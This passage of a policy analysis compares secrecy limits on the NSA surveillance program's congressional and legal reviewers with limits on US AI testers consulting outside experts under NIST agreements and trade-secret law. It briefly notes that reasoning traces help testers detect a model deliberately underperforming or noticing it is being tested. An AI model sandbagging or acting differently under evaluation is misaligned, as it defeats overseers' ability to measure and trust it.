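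Rockefeller released the letter on December 19. In an accompanying statement, he said the administration had never given the briefed members "an opportunity to either approve or disapprove" the program and had barred them from discussing it with colleagues, including others on the intelligence committees. When reporters asked White House spokesman Scott McClellan how the members could have acted on what they heard, he replied, "You should ask members of Congress that question," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*.

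Cheney later dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself. In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, he said that when he asked the leaders, they told him the program should continue and the administration did not need authorization from Congress, and that "nobody objected". He was probably describing the March 2004 meeting, since Gonzales also placed the discussion of new legislation there. If so, Pelosi's account contradicts him. Cheney's claim that Rockefeller had lost the letter is also doubtful. NBC News reported that Rockefeller retrieved it from the committee's secure offices, and even Roberts, who was attacking Rockefeller at the time, said the copy had been in the committee's vault.

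### Roberts's rebuttal and Rockefeller's answer

Roberts responded the day after Rockefeller released the letter, in a statement published in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*. Referring to the powers available to a senator, he said, "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." He thought a senator with real concerns could have discussed them with him or other briefed members, objected to Cheney during a briefing or pursued legislation. Roberts said Rockefeller had never asked him or the committee to act. He also said he remembered Rockefeller voicing support for the program many times, most recently two weeks earlier.

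Rockefeller replied that he had raised his concerns "from the first day I learned of this program" with Cheney and others who had been briefed. He said the White House had never addressed those concerns, and that the real question was whether the administration had met its legal duty to inform Congress fully.

The letter gives some support to Rockefeller's claim that he raised concerns at the meeting. In its first line he wrote that he wanted to "reiterate" his concerns about matters "we discussed today". This suggests that Cheney had been at the meeting and would have known if Rockefeller had raised nothing there. Roberts was there too, but two and a half years later he said only that he did not recall an objection.

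Roberts's claim that Rockefeller supported the program is harder to dismiss. Before the *Times* published its story, Hayden asked Rockefeller to contact the newspaper's editors, express support for the program and warn them that the article would harm national security. Rockefeller did not, but Hayden would have been less likely to ask someone he considered an opponent. Rockefeller may have valued the surveillance while doubting that it was legal, in which case he and Roberts could both have accurately remembered parts of the same conversations.

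Rockefeller also did not answer one of Roberts's points in his reply. He said he had told other briefed members about his concerns, but he did not claim to have asked the committee's chair to act on them.

### What he could have done

Rockefeller could have discussed the program with people besides the other three committee leaders. The NSA draft shows that by June 2002 officials had also briefed Graham, Pelosi and Senators Richard Shelby, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens. Pelosi would have been a natural ally because, according to The Washington Times (2005), she had sent the administration a classified letter with her own concerns. It is unclear whether Rockefeller knew who else had been briefed or knew about Pelosi's letter.

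These conversations could have shown him that he was not alone, and two leaders objecting together would have been harder to ignore. But the conversations would probably not have settled whether the program was legal. Harman wrote that it had not occurred to her that the administration was violating the surveillance law, and Graham did not remember hearing about the part that raised the problem.

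Asking the committee to act would have meant telling its members about the program. The administration prohibited that, although arguably no statute did, so Rockefeller might have challenged the prohibition. He would also have needed Roberts's support. In early 2006, after the program became public, Rockefeller asked the committee to investigate it. According to his office's *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote* (2006), Roberts used a procedural maneuver on February 16 to prevent a vote. A request in 2003 would have had even less chance, because Rockefeller could not have explained it to most of his colleagues.

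Rockefeller could also have proposed legislation. The Senate was already voting to restrict Total Information Awareness, and he could have proposed a broader limit on searching Americans' data without mentioning the NSA. But other senators would have voted on it without knowing its main purpose, and without counsel he could not have been sure that the wording covered the program. The administration was also claiming that the President's constitutional powers allowed him to bypass the existing surveillance law, so it might have made the same claim about a new one.

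Rockefeller's most practical step was probably to write again and ask for something specific, such as clearance for Mellon or a committee lawyer. Adler and colleagues mention no second letter to Cheney about the program before it became public. Rockefeller could have pressed harder without breaking any secrecy rule, though he told NBC News that a letter was his only recourse. Even then, the White House would have had to agree before a lawyer of his choosing could examine the program.

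### The access granted in 2006

Public disclosure of the program got Rockefeller more access than his letter had. On February 8, 2006, he wrote to President Bush asking him to stop withholding information from most of the committee. In March, the administration agreed to a seven-member subcommittee, including Roberts and Rockefeller, to oversee the program. Rockefeller chose Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin to join him.

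The rest of the committee did not learn about the program until the administration needed it to consider Bush's nomination of Hayden to lead the CIA. Hayden's confirmation hearing was set for May 18, and Roberts insisted that every member know about the program first, according to his press release, *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee* (2006). Officials briefed all members of the House and Senate intelligence committees on May 17. Rockefeller, who said he had fought for this "since the beginning", called it the first sign that the White House was serious about oversight.

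The briefings also limited what the new members could say. Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006) reported that Republican strategists saw this as a benefit, because the rules on classified information would force briefed lawmakers to temper their public comments. Members still depended on officials to decide what to tell them. After his first briefing, Senator Evan Bayh said, "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know."

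Rockefeller had been asking since February 2006 for the President's orders authorizing the program and the legal opinions behind it. By September he had received only a fax of talking points, forwarded from the NSA's legal office. The committee did not get access to the orders and opinions until October 2007, when it was preparing to rewrite the surveillance law.

In 2006, access to the program expanded to the full committee and three staff members, but not the minority counsel. Rockefeller could then discuss the program with all his committee colleagues but still could not ask the counsel whether it was legal.

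## What was missed when one lawyer reviewed the surveillance program

The White House controlled which government lawyers and members of Congress could know about the President's Surveillance Program. For the program's first 20 months, one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote all of the department's legal analysis of it. His successors found legal and factual mistakes in his analysis, and in March 2004 the department refused to certify the program as legal.

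The details come mostly from the government's own investigation, by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments and three intelligence bodies. Their short public report of July 2009 found that the program had "received too little legal review at its inception", in the words of a *New York Times* article that Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office reproduced in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). Their longer report (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009) was at first entirely classified. A redacted version was released in April 2015 after a lawsuit by the *Times*, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2015), which announced a less redacted version in January 2016 (DOJ OIG, 2016).

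### Who could work on the legal review

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes legal opinions for the attorney general, the White House and other agencies. Jay Bybee, who led the office from November 2001 to March 2003, told investigators that two of its deputies normally review each opinion before the head of the office approves it. He called this the "two Deputy rule" and said its purpose was to ensure sound research and analysis.

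Yoo was one of the deputies, and no second deputy reviewed his opinions on the surveillance program. Neither did Bybee, who did not know that Yoo was writing them. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009) reports that before Yoo's last weeks at the department, the White House had read in only two other people there, Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, who represented the government before the court that approves intelligence wiretaps. Baker got access only after he came upon "strange, unattributed" language that hinted at a secret program. Ashcroft asked the White House to read in his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, but it did not.

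Ashcroft certified the program on October 4, 2001, apparently the same day he learned of it. Yoo had written memos about a hypothetical surveillance program, but his first opinion on the real one is dated November 2, four weeks after the certification. He acknowledged in the opinion that it "has not undergone the usual editing and review process" because of secrecy and time pressure.

Yoo's main argument concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally requires a court order for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. By its terms, the act is the only legal route for such surveillance. Yoo argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally limit the President's powers as commander in chief. He saw the act as a "safe harbor" for officials who followed it, but one that could not bind the President on matters of national security.

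Gonzales, the White House counsel, understood that Yoo asked colleagues particular legal questions without telling them what the answers were for, then put the answers together himself. Yoo could learn a good deal this way, but only about questions he had already thought to ask. Colleagues who knew nothing of the program could not tell him that he had misunderstood how the NSA collected its data.

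The NSA's own lawyers knew much more about the collection than Yoo did, and they also thought it was legal. *The Magic Lawyering Behind Stellar Wind*, by emptywheel, reports that on October 5, 2001, the agency's general counsel, Robert Deitz, told Hayden, its director, that the program, code-named Stellar Wind, was lawful. Deitz added that the Supreme Court would probably agree, though not unanimously. But the NSA's lawyers and Yoo did not coordinate their advice, so the lawyers who knew the facts could not correct the one writing the opinions.

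When Deitz asked to see the Justice Department's opinion, Vice President Cheney's counsel, David Addington, refused but read him a few paragraphs over the phone. Addington turned down a second NSA request on December 8, 2003, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread, NSA IG Report* (2013). The NSA officials did not think they needed the opinions to run the program but thought seeing them would help, according to the agency's draft report, quoted in Daily Kos' *They don't need no stinking memos*.

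Yoo also had at least one chance to correct the factual errors himself. An NSA lawyer recalled that Yoo came to the agency for a briefing sometime after he wrote the November 2001 opinion. His later opinions did not describe the program any more accurately.

### What the next lawyers found

Patrick Philbin took over from Yoo in late May 2003. Addington told him to advise only the attorney general and not to discuss the program with Baker. Philbin talked to Baker anyway and visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the program worked. His experience as a telecommunications lawyer in private practice helped.

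He noticed that Yoo had left out a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. This mattered because Yoo's opinions assumed that the act did not expressly apply to wartime. If Congress had considered war and allowed only 15 days, it was much harder to argue that it had left the President free to ignore the act throughout a war.

Philbin also found errors in a summary Yoo prepared, which helped persuade him that "the whole legal analysis was screwed up". The released reports show that Yoo misdescribed some of the NSA's collection, but they redact most of the specifics, so outsiders can't tell exactly what he got wrong or how much the errors should have affected his conclusions.

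Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, and Philbin pressed Addington to give him access to the program. The White House did so on November 17, making Goldsmith the first head of the office to have access. Yoo had argued that the President could override an act of Congress, and Goldsmith criticized him for not discussing *Youngstown*, a leading precedent on how far a President can go in wartime without Congress. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

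None of this stopped the program immediately. In August 2003 Philbin told Ashcroft that Yoo's reasoning was flawed but his conclusions were probably right, and advised him to keep certifying the program. Goldsmith gave the same advice in December and January because he had not yet concluded that the program was illegal. Ashcroft certified the program about 20 times, relying on Yoo's analysis.

### Comey's refusal and the July 2004 court order

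On December 18, 2003, Goldsmith asked the White House to read James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, into the program. He thought he would need someone of Comey's rank to convince the White House that the program had legal problems. According to his notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]" at the idea but relented in late January 2004. The five Inspectors General date Comey's briefing to March 12, 2004, which must be a mistake, because by their own account he was discussing the program with Ashcroft on March 4.

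Comey agreed with Goldsmith and Philbin, and Ashcroft did too at that March 4 lunch. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill and went to the hospital, leaving Comey to exercise the attorney general's powers a week before the President's current authorization expired.

Gonzales then asked for a letter stating that Yoo's old opinions covered the program. To answer him, the three lawyers compared the opinions with what the NSA was doing and concluded that the opinions did not accurately describe it. On March 9 Gonzales proposed a 30-day extension. Goldsmith would not recommend one, since parts of the program lacked legal support, and Comey would not certify the program.

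On the evening of March 10, a few hours after officials had briefed congressional leaders on the dispute, Gonzales and White House chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft told them his objections, then pointed to Comey and said that Comey was the attorney general. The next morning, President Bush signed a new authorization, which Gonzales certified instead of the attorney general.

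Several officials considered resigning, including Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller. When Comey told Bush about the legal concerns on March 12, he got the impression that Bush was hearing some of them for the first time, although the President's staff had known about them for weeks. Confining the debate to so few people may have left even the President poorly informed.

Gonzales at first replied to Comey that the President had settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. Then, facing the possible loss of the Justice Department's leadership, the White House agreed to change the program, starting on March 19. The reports redact what it gave up. emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013) identifies bulk internet metadata collection as one of two practices that Goldsmith and Comey forced Bush to halt, at least temporarily.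 (Metadata here means records of which internet addresses were in contact, without the contents of the messages.)

On May 6, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a new opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004). They argued that Congress had permitted surveillance of al-Qaeda in its resolution authorizing military force after the September 11 attacks, so the President did not have to override FISA to carry it out. The interception of calls and emails continued on this new legal basis.

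The bulk collection of internet metadata also resumed. On July 14, 2004, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who presided over the FISA court, approved it for 90 days. The government had proposed that ten analysts have access to the data and that one of seven senior officials approve each search. Analysts needed a reasonable suspicion that an address had ties to the groups under investigation, and the judge added that activities protected by the First Amendment could not provide that suspicion. She also required a log of every search. Several officials considered the order a great success that gave the government all the authority it had wanted. The court later found that the NSA had "violated its own proposed limitations".

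So a court would allow much the same practice under a statute, with a judge setting the conditions, and the first review had missed that option. The order has limited value as confirmation, however, because Kollar-Kotelly was in some ways as isolated as Yoo. Until January 2006 no other sitting judge on her court knew about the program, and her requests to have more of them cleared failed.

### Whether more reviewers made the difference

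The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on Yoo alone "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed. It criticized the White House for restricting access but also said Ashcroft was responsible for recognizing that he needed more lawyers. Daniel Levin, who led the Office of Legal Counsel after Goldsmith, said the later opinions were better because several people had input, not because the lawyers who wrote them were "smarter" than Yoo.

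Philbin, the lawyer who found the errors in 2003, had been a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel since a week before the September 11 attacks, so under the usual rule he could have been the second deputy to read Yoo's first opinion. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General considered him a logical choice to help, given his background in telecommunications. In the fall of 2001, Yoo discussed some general surveillance issues with him and mentioned that he had instructions to work on the matter alone.

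But Philbin found the first errors largely by himself. In the summer of 2003 he was the only lawyer in the department analyzing the program, as Yoo had been before him, but he had more time and a set of existing opinions to check. Yoo had written his first opinion within weeks of the attacks. Comey described him as "an aggressive advocate for executive power" and thought that White House officials "got what they ordered" when they asked Yoo for opinions and restricted who could see them. If Comey was right, they might also have picked a second reviewer who agreed with Yoo.

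Goldsmith and Yoo also differed in judgment, and access to the same arguments did not lead people to agree. Gonzales heard Goldsmith's objections several times and still told Goldsmith on March 9 that Yoo's opinions were good enough.

Yoo also advised on a secret program for interrogating detainees, which offers a rough comparison. At least three lawyers from his office, including Bybee and Philbin, worked on those opinions or supervised him, and he regularly consulted lawyers elsewhere in government. Even though more lawyers read this work, including one who later criticized Yoo's surveillance opinions in detail, the Justice Department's ethics office investigated whether the analysis met professional standards.

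Much of the investigators' account comes from the officials who rejected Yoo's analysis, because Yoo and Ashcroft declined to be interviewed and Addington did not respond.

Wider access in 2001 would probably have exposed the factual errors, since an NSA lawyer could have corrected them without sharing Goldsmith's views on presidential power. A different legal conclusion is much less certain, because it would have depended on who the extra lawyers were and whether the White House would listen to them.

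### Weighing another reviewer against another possible leak

A simple calculation, using hypothetical numbers rather than data from the surveillance program, compares the benefit of adding reviewers with the risk of leaks. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 0.3 chance of finding a particular flaw and a 0.01 chance of leaking the secret. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss the flaw is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. Similarly, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

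| People told | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 8 | 94% | 8% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 33% |

Having three reviewers instead of one more than doubles the chance of catching the flaw and raises the risk of a leak by about two percentage points. Going from eight reviewers to 40 raises the chance of catching it by only six points and the risk of a leak by 25. On these numbers, there is a good case for telling a few reviewers but not for telling dozens.

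Real reviewers are rarely independent, though, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. This reduces what each additional reviewer adds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody with that training would notice the flaw, and that otherwise each reviewer finds it with probability 0.6. One person working alone still finds it 30% of the time, but three people together now find it only 47% of the time, and five find it just under 50% of the time, which is the limit however many similar reviewers are added.

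Reviewers who rely on the same source can also miss the same errors. If Yoo's description of the NSA's collection was wrong, ten more constitutional lawyers who read only that description would not have discovered the error, while one NSA engineer might have seen it at once. Kollar-Kotelly had this problem in 2002. When she asked about the program's legal basis, the Justice Department answered with a letter, signed by Yoo, that essentially repeated his November 2001 opinion and did not analyze the program's specifics. She could read the letter at the White House but could not keep it.

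The added risk of telling one more person also depends on how many already know. Gonzales defended the restrictions by saying that the program needed enough operational staff to run it, but that extra lawyers were worth less because all lawyers will "have opinions". DOJ OIG replied that hundreds of operational staff had access during the same period and that a few more lawyers would not have jeopardized national security. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% per person, a secret known to 300 people has about a 95% chance of leaking, and telling two more lawyers raises that by about a tenth of a percentage point.

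## What AI testing agreements say about consulting outsiders

NIST has kept its testing agreements with AI companies private, and its public descriptions of them do not cover whether a government tester may consult an outside expert about a result. Related contracts show that NIST can let outsiders see test material if the company agrees. However, it is a federal crime for a government tester to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority, even to one adviser.

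### What the public knows about the agreements

In August 2024 the US testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each lets the center examine the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A NIST spokesperson declined to share the memorandums with the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to its article *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The phrase suggests that the documents contain something the companies want to protect, but it doesn't show what the documents require of testers.

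The 2024 announcement named one adviser outside the US government, the UK AI Safety Institute. The center planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with it. FedScoop reported that the two institutes had a separate memorandum on working toward a common approach to testing. British staff could hardly help with feedback on a model without learning something about how it had performed, so the companies had probably agreed to some sharing with them. This inference concerns a government partner with its own secrecy rules, and it might not extend to an outside expert such as a university biologist.

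The center and the two companies have since renegotiated their agreements. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST attributed the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. At the same time, it announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It wrote that they support "information-sharing" and a clear understanding of AI capabilities "in government". This wording describes sharing between companies and officials, and perhaps between agencies. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute. That could mean the new terms are narrower, but it's weak evidence because the announcement is only a few paragraphs long.

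The description of these agreements became hard to find for a while. The Commerce Department's page about them had disappeared by May 11, six days after it went up, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told the center to remove its announcement while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

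The same article has the most direct evidence that outside researchers have seen some of the center's work. As a civilian agency, the center had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers before officials halted its public reports in June 2026. The article doesn't specify whether those researchers saw results during a test, when their advice would have been most useful, or only after the center had reached its conclusions.

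A lawsuit over a related document has not helped. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked several agencies for the text of a new White House framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority for the framework (Protect Democracy, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). The group sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The administration refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its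 AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the legal grounds for withholding the framework: classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal or privileged government communications.

The framework is separate from the center's agreements with companies, and the government's reply covered four offices, including the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but not NIST, so the refusal is not evidence about the terms that bind the center's testers. It does suggest that officials now have more reasons for secrecy than they gave in 2024, when NIST cited only commercial concerns. If the framework is partly classified, a tester working under it might need both the government's and the company's permission to consult someone.

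### How NIST's research consortium handles outside help

NIST does disclose some terms of another kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is standard between a federal laboratory and an outside party. NIST uses a CRADA for its AI Consortium (called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026), a group of outside organizations that helps it develop ways to measure AI systems.

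The consortium's CRADA is comparable to the agreement under which the center tests unreleased models, but separate from it. NIST's approved public description of the consortium states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there. The CRADA still shows how NIST controls who helps with joint AI research.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, sets strict rules for consulting outsiders. Only organizations can join the consortium, and NIST screens them. Each member's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) must name everyone who contributes, including people who help informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or other members. A new person cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. For example, if a member's biologist wants an unlisted colleague to check a measurement method, the biologist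 must get NIST to add the colleague before asking for help. Members therefore need permission to consult someone new, at least when the adviser's help amounts to taking part in the research.

These rules show that NIST already has a procedure for admitting outside specialists, but they bind the members and don't specify whom NIST's own staff may consult. NIST is also restarting a consortium group on chemical and biological security, in which members share approaches to measuring AI capabilities in those fields. A government tester could presumably ask the group how to design a biology test, but perhaps not about an unreleased model's answers.

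The FAQ also limits what members can tell the public. They may use a prescribed statement about the consortium and repost NIST's announcements, but they must submit drafts of outside pieces, such as op-eds, to NIST for clearance. A member could therefore be free to discuss a problem with named colleagues but need clearance to write about it in a newspaper.

### What a CRADA treats as confidential

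NIST's website offers the consortium's CRADA template to "qualifying applicants". NIST's general template, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), is based on section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code and lets the parties agree on exceptions and changes to its standard terms. So even if the testing agreements are CRADAs, the template would not show what a particular company had negotiated.

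The Energy Department's National Energy Technology Laboratory uses a model contract that shows how such agreements can define secrecy. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026) has two categories of protected information:

- "Proprietary Information" is a trade secret, or confidential commercial or financial information, that someone developed at private expense outside the CRADA and marked as proprietary.
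- "Protected CRADA Information" is information that the joint work itself produces, if one of the parties marks it as protected and it would have been proprietary had it come from a non-federal source.

In AI testing, the first category would cover a company's notes on how it trained a model, if the company marked them. The second could cover the transcript of a test in which the model explained how to grow a dangerous virus. The company didn't write the transcript, but it could argue that the transcript deserves protection because it shows what an unreleased product can do. Under terms like these, testers might have to treat their own results as confidential. The contract's rules about who may receive protected information would determine whether they could show the transcript to a virologist.

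In its announcements, NIST calls the 2024 agreements memorandums of understanding and the 2026 ones simply "agreements", so it's unclear whether any of them is also a CRADA. The center uses CRADAs for other work, including one with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI without exposing the underlying data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

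### A NIST contract that lets outsiders see test results

A more permissive contract comes from another NIST program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Companies submit chatbots to the program, individual users try them out, and trained assessors evaluate logs of the conversations. NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* for ARIA covers most of the points that matter for consultation:

- The company's connecting software and access credentials are proprietary. The chatbot's replies are not.
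- NIST may not pass on the proprietary material except as the contract allows.
- Outside contractors may build and run the test interface, and they see the chatbot's replies and early results. NIST remains responsible for meeting its obligations under the contract.
- NIST must delete the proprietary material within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one secure copy to show that it followed the rules.
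- NIST may publish anonymized replies, scores and its own analysis, and may share the replies and scores with other companies in the program.

This contract does not bar testers from consulting outsiders about the anonymized results. A tester who found a strange pattern in them could show the conversations to a linguist or psychologist without asking the company. The company can leave the program with 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using the replies it already has.

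ARIA is a poor guide to how companies would treat a frontier model, though. Its three test scenarios involve avoiding television spoilers, planning meals and giving directions, and the contract rules out using the tests for oversight. A competitor would learn little from a chatbot's meal plans. A company would be much less likely to agree that an unreleased model's answers are not proprietary, because they could show how far ahead the company is. If the company has removed the model's safeguards, the answers could also help someone carry out an attack.

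The ARIA contract shows that NIST has no general policy against letting contractors and outside assessors work with AI test results, but it is weaker evidence about the companies. The contract treats access to a system as confidential, but not what the system produces. If the frontier testing agreements made the same distinction, testers could consult widely about results while protecting the model. If they treat every output as confidential, a tester could need permission to show even one answer to anyone outside the government.

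The contract also preserves federal employees' legal rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing or serious public dangers to an inspector general. These rights help an employee who wants to warn someone in authority, but they don't authorize the employee to ask an independent scientist whether a warning is justified.

### The Trade Secrets Act and CRADA secrecy

A federal tester has duties of secrecy even if the testing agreement has no nondisclosure term. The main one comes from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It prohibits federal officers and employees from disclosing certain business information they learn through their work, if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". The information includes trade secrets and details of a company's processes and operations. An employee who breaks the law faces a fine (generally up to $100,000), up to a year in prison, or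 both, and must be removed from their job.

The act treats telling one person a secret in private the same as publishing it, so it restricts consultation more than a law against publication alone would. A tester who shows a company's training method to a trusted professor has disclosed it, even if the tester has good motives and the professor promises to keep quiet and has no connection to a competitor.

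The Trade Secrets Act prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law." A statute can authorize disclosure, and so can some regulations. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can do so only if it has the force of law, which requires a grant of authority from Congress. An office manager's informal approval would not be enough. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

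The simplest solution is for the company to consent, because the secrecy exists for its benefit. A contract clause allowing NIST to share material with approved specialists would normally remove the problem. The ARIA contract does something similar by naming contractors as recipients. Without such a clause, the tester or NIST's lawyers would have to decide whether the information is a protected secret and whether any law allows sharing it.

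Many of a tester's questions may not involve secret information. For example, a tester can ask a biologist whether a laboratory method would work without revealing which company's model proposed it. This is harder if the method is unusual enough to identify the model, or if the expert needs to see the whole conversation to judge whether the model understood what it was doing.

It is also less clear how the act applies to a tester's own measurements, because the company provides the model but the government designs the test and records the score. The act covers information that officials learn through an examination, so it could cover a detailed result that reveals how a company's product works. It seems less likely to cover a general statement that a model did better than its predecessor. The act was not written with AI models in mind, so a cautious tester might well withhold both kinds of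 information.

If an agreement is a CRADA, section 3710a(c)(7) of title 15 bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from the company, with no end date. The laboratory may also protect confidential results of the joint work for up to five years after they are developed. Because this second protection is optional, NIST could agree to share results with outside specialists while still keeping the company's own secrets. The provision has no criminal penalty of its own, but a federal employee who violated it could also violate the Trade Secrets Act.

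Both laws restrict what testers may reveal, but neither requires them to work alone, and a company or the government can authorize more people to receive that information. Rockefeller also needed permission to bring in an adviser in 2003, but the testers' legal position is clearer in one respect, because a statute with specific penalties is easier to interpret than an unwritten custom.

### Experts inside the government

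Testers may have less need for outsiders if they can reach good specialists in other agencies. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) exists partly for this purpose. When the center announced it in November 2024, its members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services departments, and included the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. A tester with a question about a pathogen or a computer attack could therefore find someone in government who knows much more about it.

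The Energy Department's 17 laboratories are probably the most important source of this help. They have expertise on nuclear weapons that hardly exists anywhere else. The Department of Energy's 2024 *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department divides the testing of AI models between the two departments. Energy leads tests of whether models could help with nuclear or radiological threats. It also tests for chemical and biological threats, in both classified and unclassified settings. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

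The memorandum allows NIST, the two departments and the laboratories to exchange and discuss information as needed for the joint work. Commerce is to negotiate with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments, so its agreements with them may include terms for sharing models with Energy. The departments' lawyers are to negotiate any further agreement needed to protect proprietary information and limit its distribution. Consulting a laboratory scientist may therefore involve some paperwork, but such consultation is clearly part of the memorandum's plan.

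Commerce's testers may not learn everything about these tests. Energy intends to share classified results with them "as necessary and appropriate", subject to security clearances and a need to know. A Commerce tester could help arrange a test of a model's nuclear risks and not be allowed to see the results. The memorandum does not specify who decides what is necessary.

Under the memorandum, Commerce intends to connect Energy with external organizations that can help with AI evaluation, such as foreign governments and "third-party evaluators." The memorandum does not restrict either department from consulting or otherwise working with other organizations or individuals, though sharing proprietary information may require a separate agreement. Because the memorandum is not legally binding, it can't override the Trade Secrets Act or a nondisclosure term in a company's contract.

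Officials signed the agreement in July and August 2024. It runs for five years, but either department can withdraw with 30 days' notice. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also relies on the departments' ordinary legal powers, so the revocation did not necessarily end the agreement. It's unclear how closely the departments still follow its terms.

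Experts in other agencies are more independent of the AI companies than the NSA's experts were of the surveillance program in 2003, because they did not build the model and have no product to defend. An Energy Department scientist who found a serious problem would not be criticizing their own work, as an NSA engineer talking to Rockefeller might have been.

Taskforce members are still part of the same executive branch, so the White House could pressure them more easily than a university professor if it wanted a model to pass or wanted to make trouble for its developer. This concern has become more practical since the center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, as described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). There is no public evidence that this has changed the advice testers receive. An independent specialist would be useful mainly for checking that advice and for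 subjects in which the government has few experts.

### What British and private testers disclose

The British government has been more open about working with outsiders. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the predecessor of the UK AI Security Institute, announced partnerships with outside organizations, including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, now called METR. When the government introduced the institute later that year, it planned voluntary channels for sharing information with companies, academics and civil society, subject to privacy and data rules.

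Neither announcement established what a specialist could see during a particular company's test. The British government has also published 2025 memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are broad, nonbinding statements about cooperation, including on AI security, not detailed contracts for access to unreleased models. They do not address whether the institute's testers may take a result to an outside expert. The British practice of hiring specialists suggests that consultation is possible with the right arrangements, but the published terms don't establish when a company must agree to it.

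METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks, said in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the report before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR noted that this requirement did not apply to the other reports on its website.

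In return for accepting tighter control over what it could publish, METR got more information about the model than testers often have. OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning traces, the text the model produces while working through a problem, and background information about the model. This material made METR's judgment more reliable, because a tester can use it to check whether a model is deliberately performing badly or has noticed that it is being tested.

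The approval requirement applies to publication, and METR's note does not address whether its staff could consult an outside expert in private. Nondisclosure agreements often bar signers from sharing confidential details without permission, but the wording of this one is not public. METR's staff are not federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act's criminal penalties would not normally apply to them. Their duties come mainly from the contract and ordinary trade secret law, so OpenAI can approve an adviser without involving the government. A federal tester working in a classified environment might need approval from both the developer and the government.

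## Limits the US government places on its own AI testers

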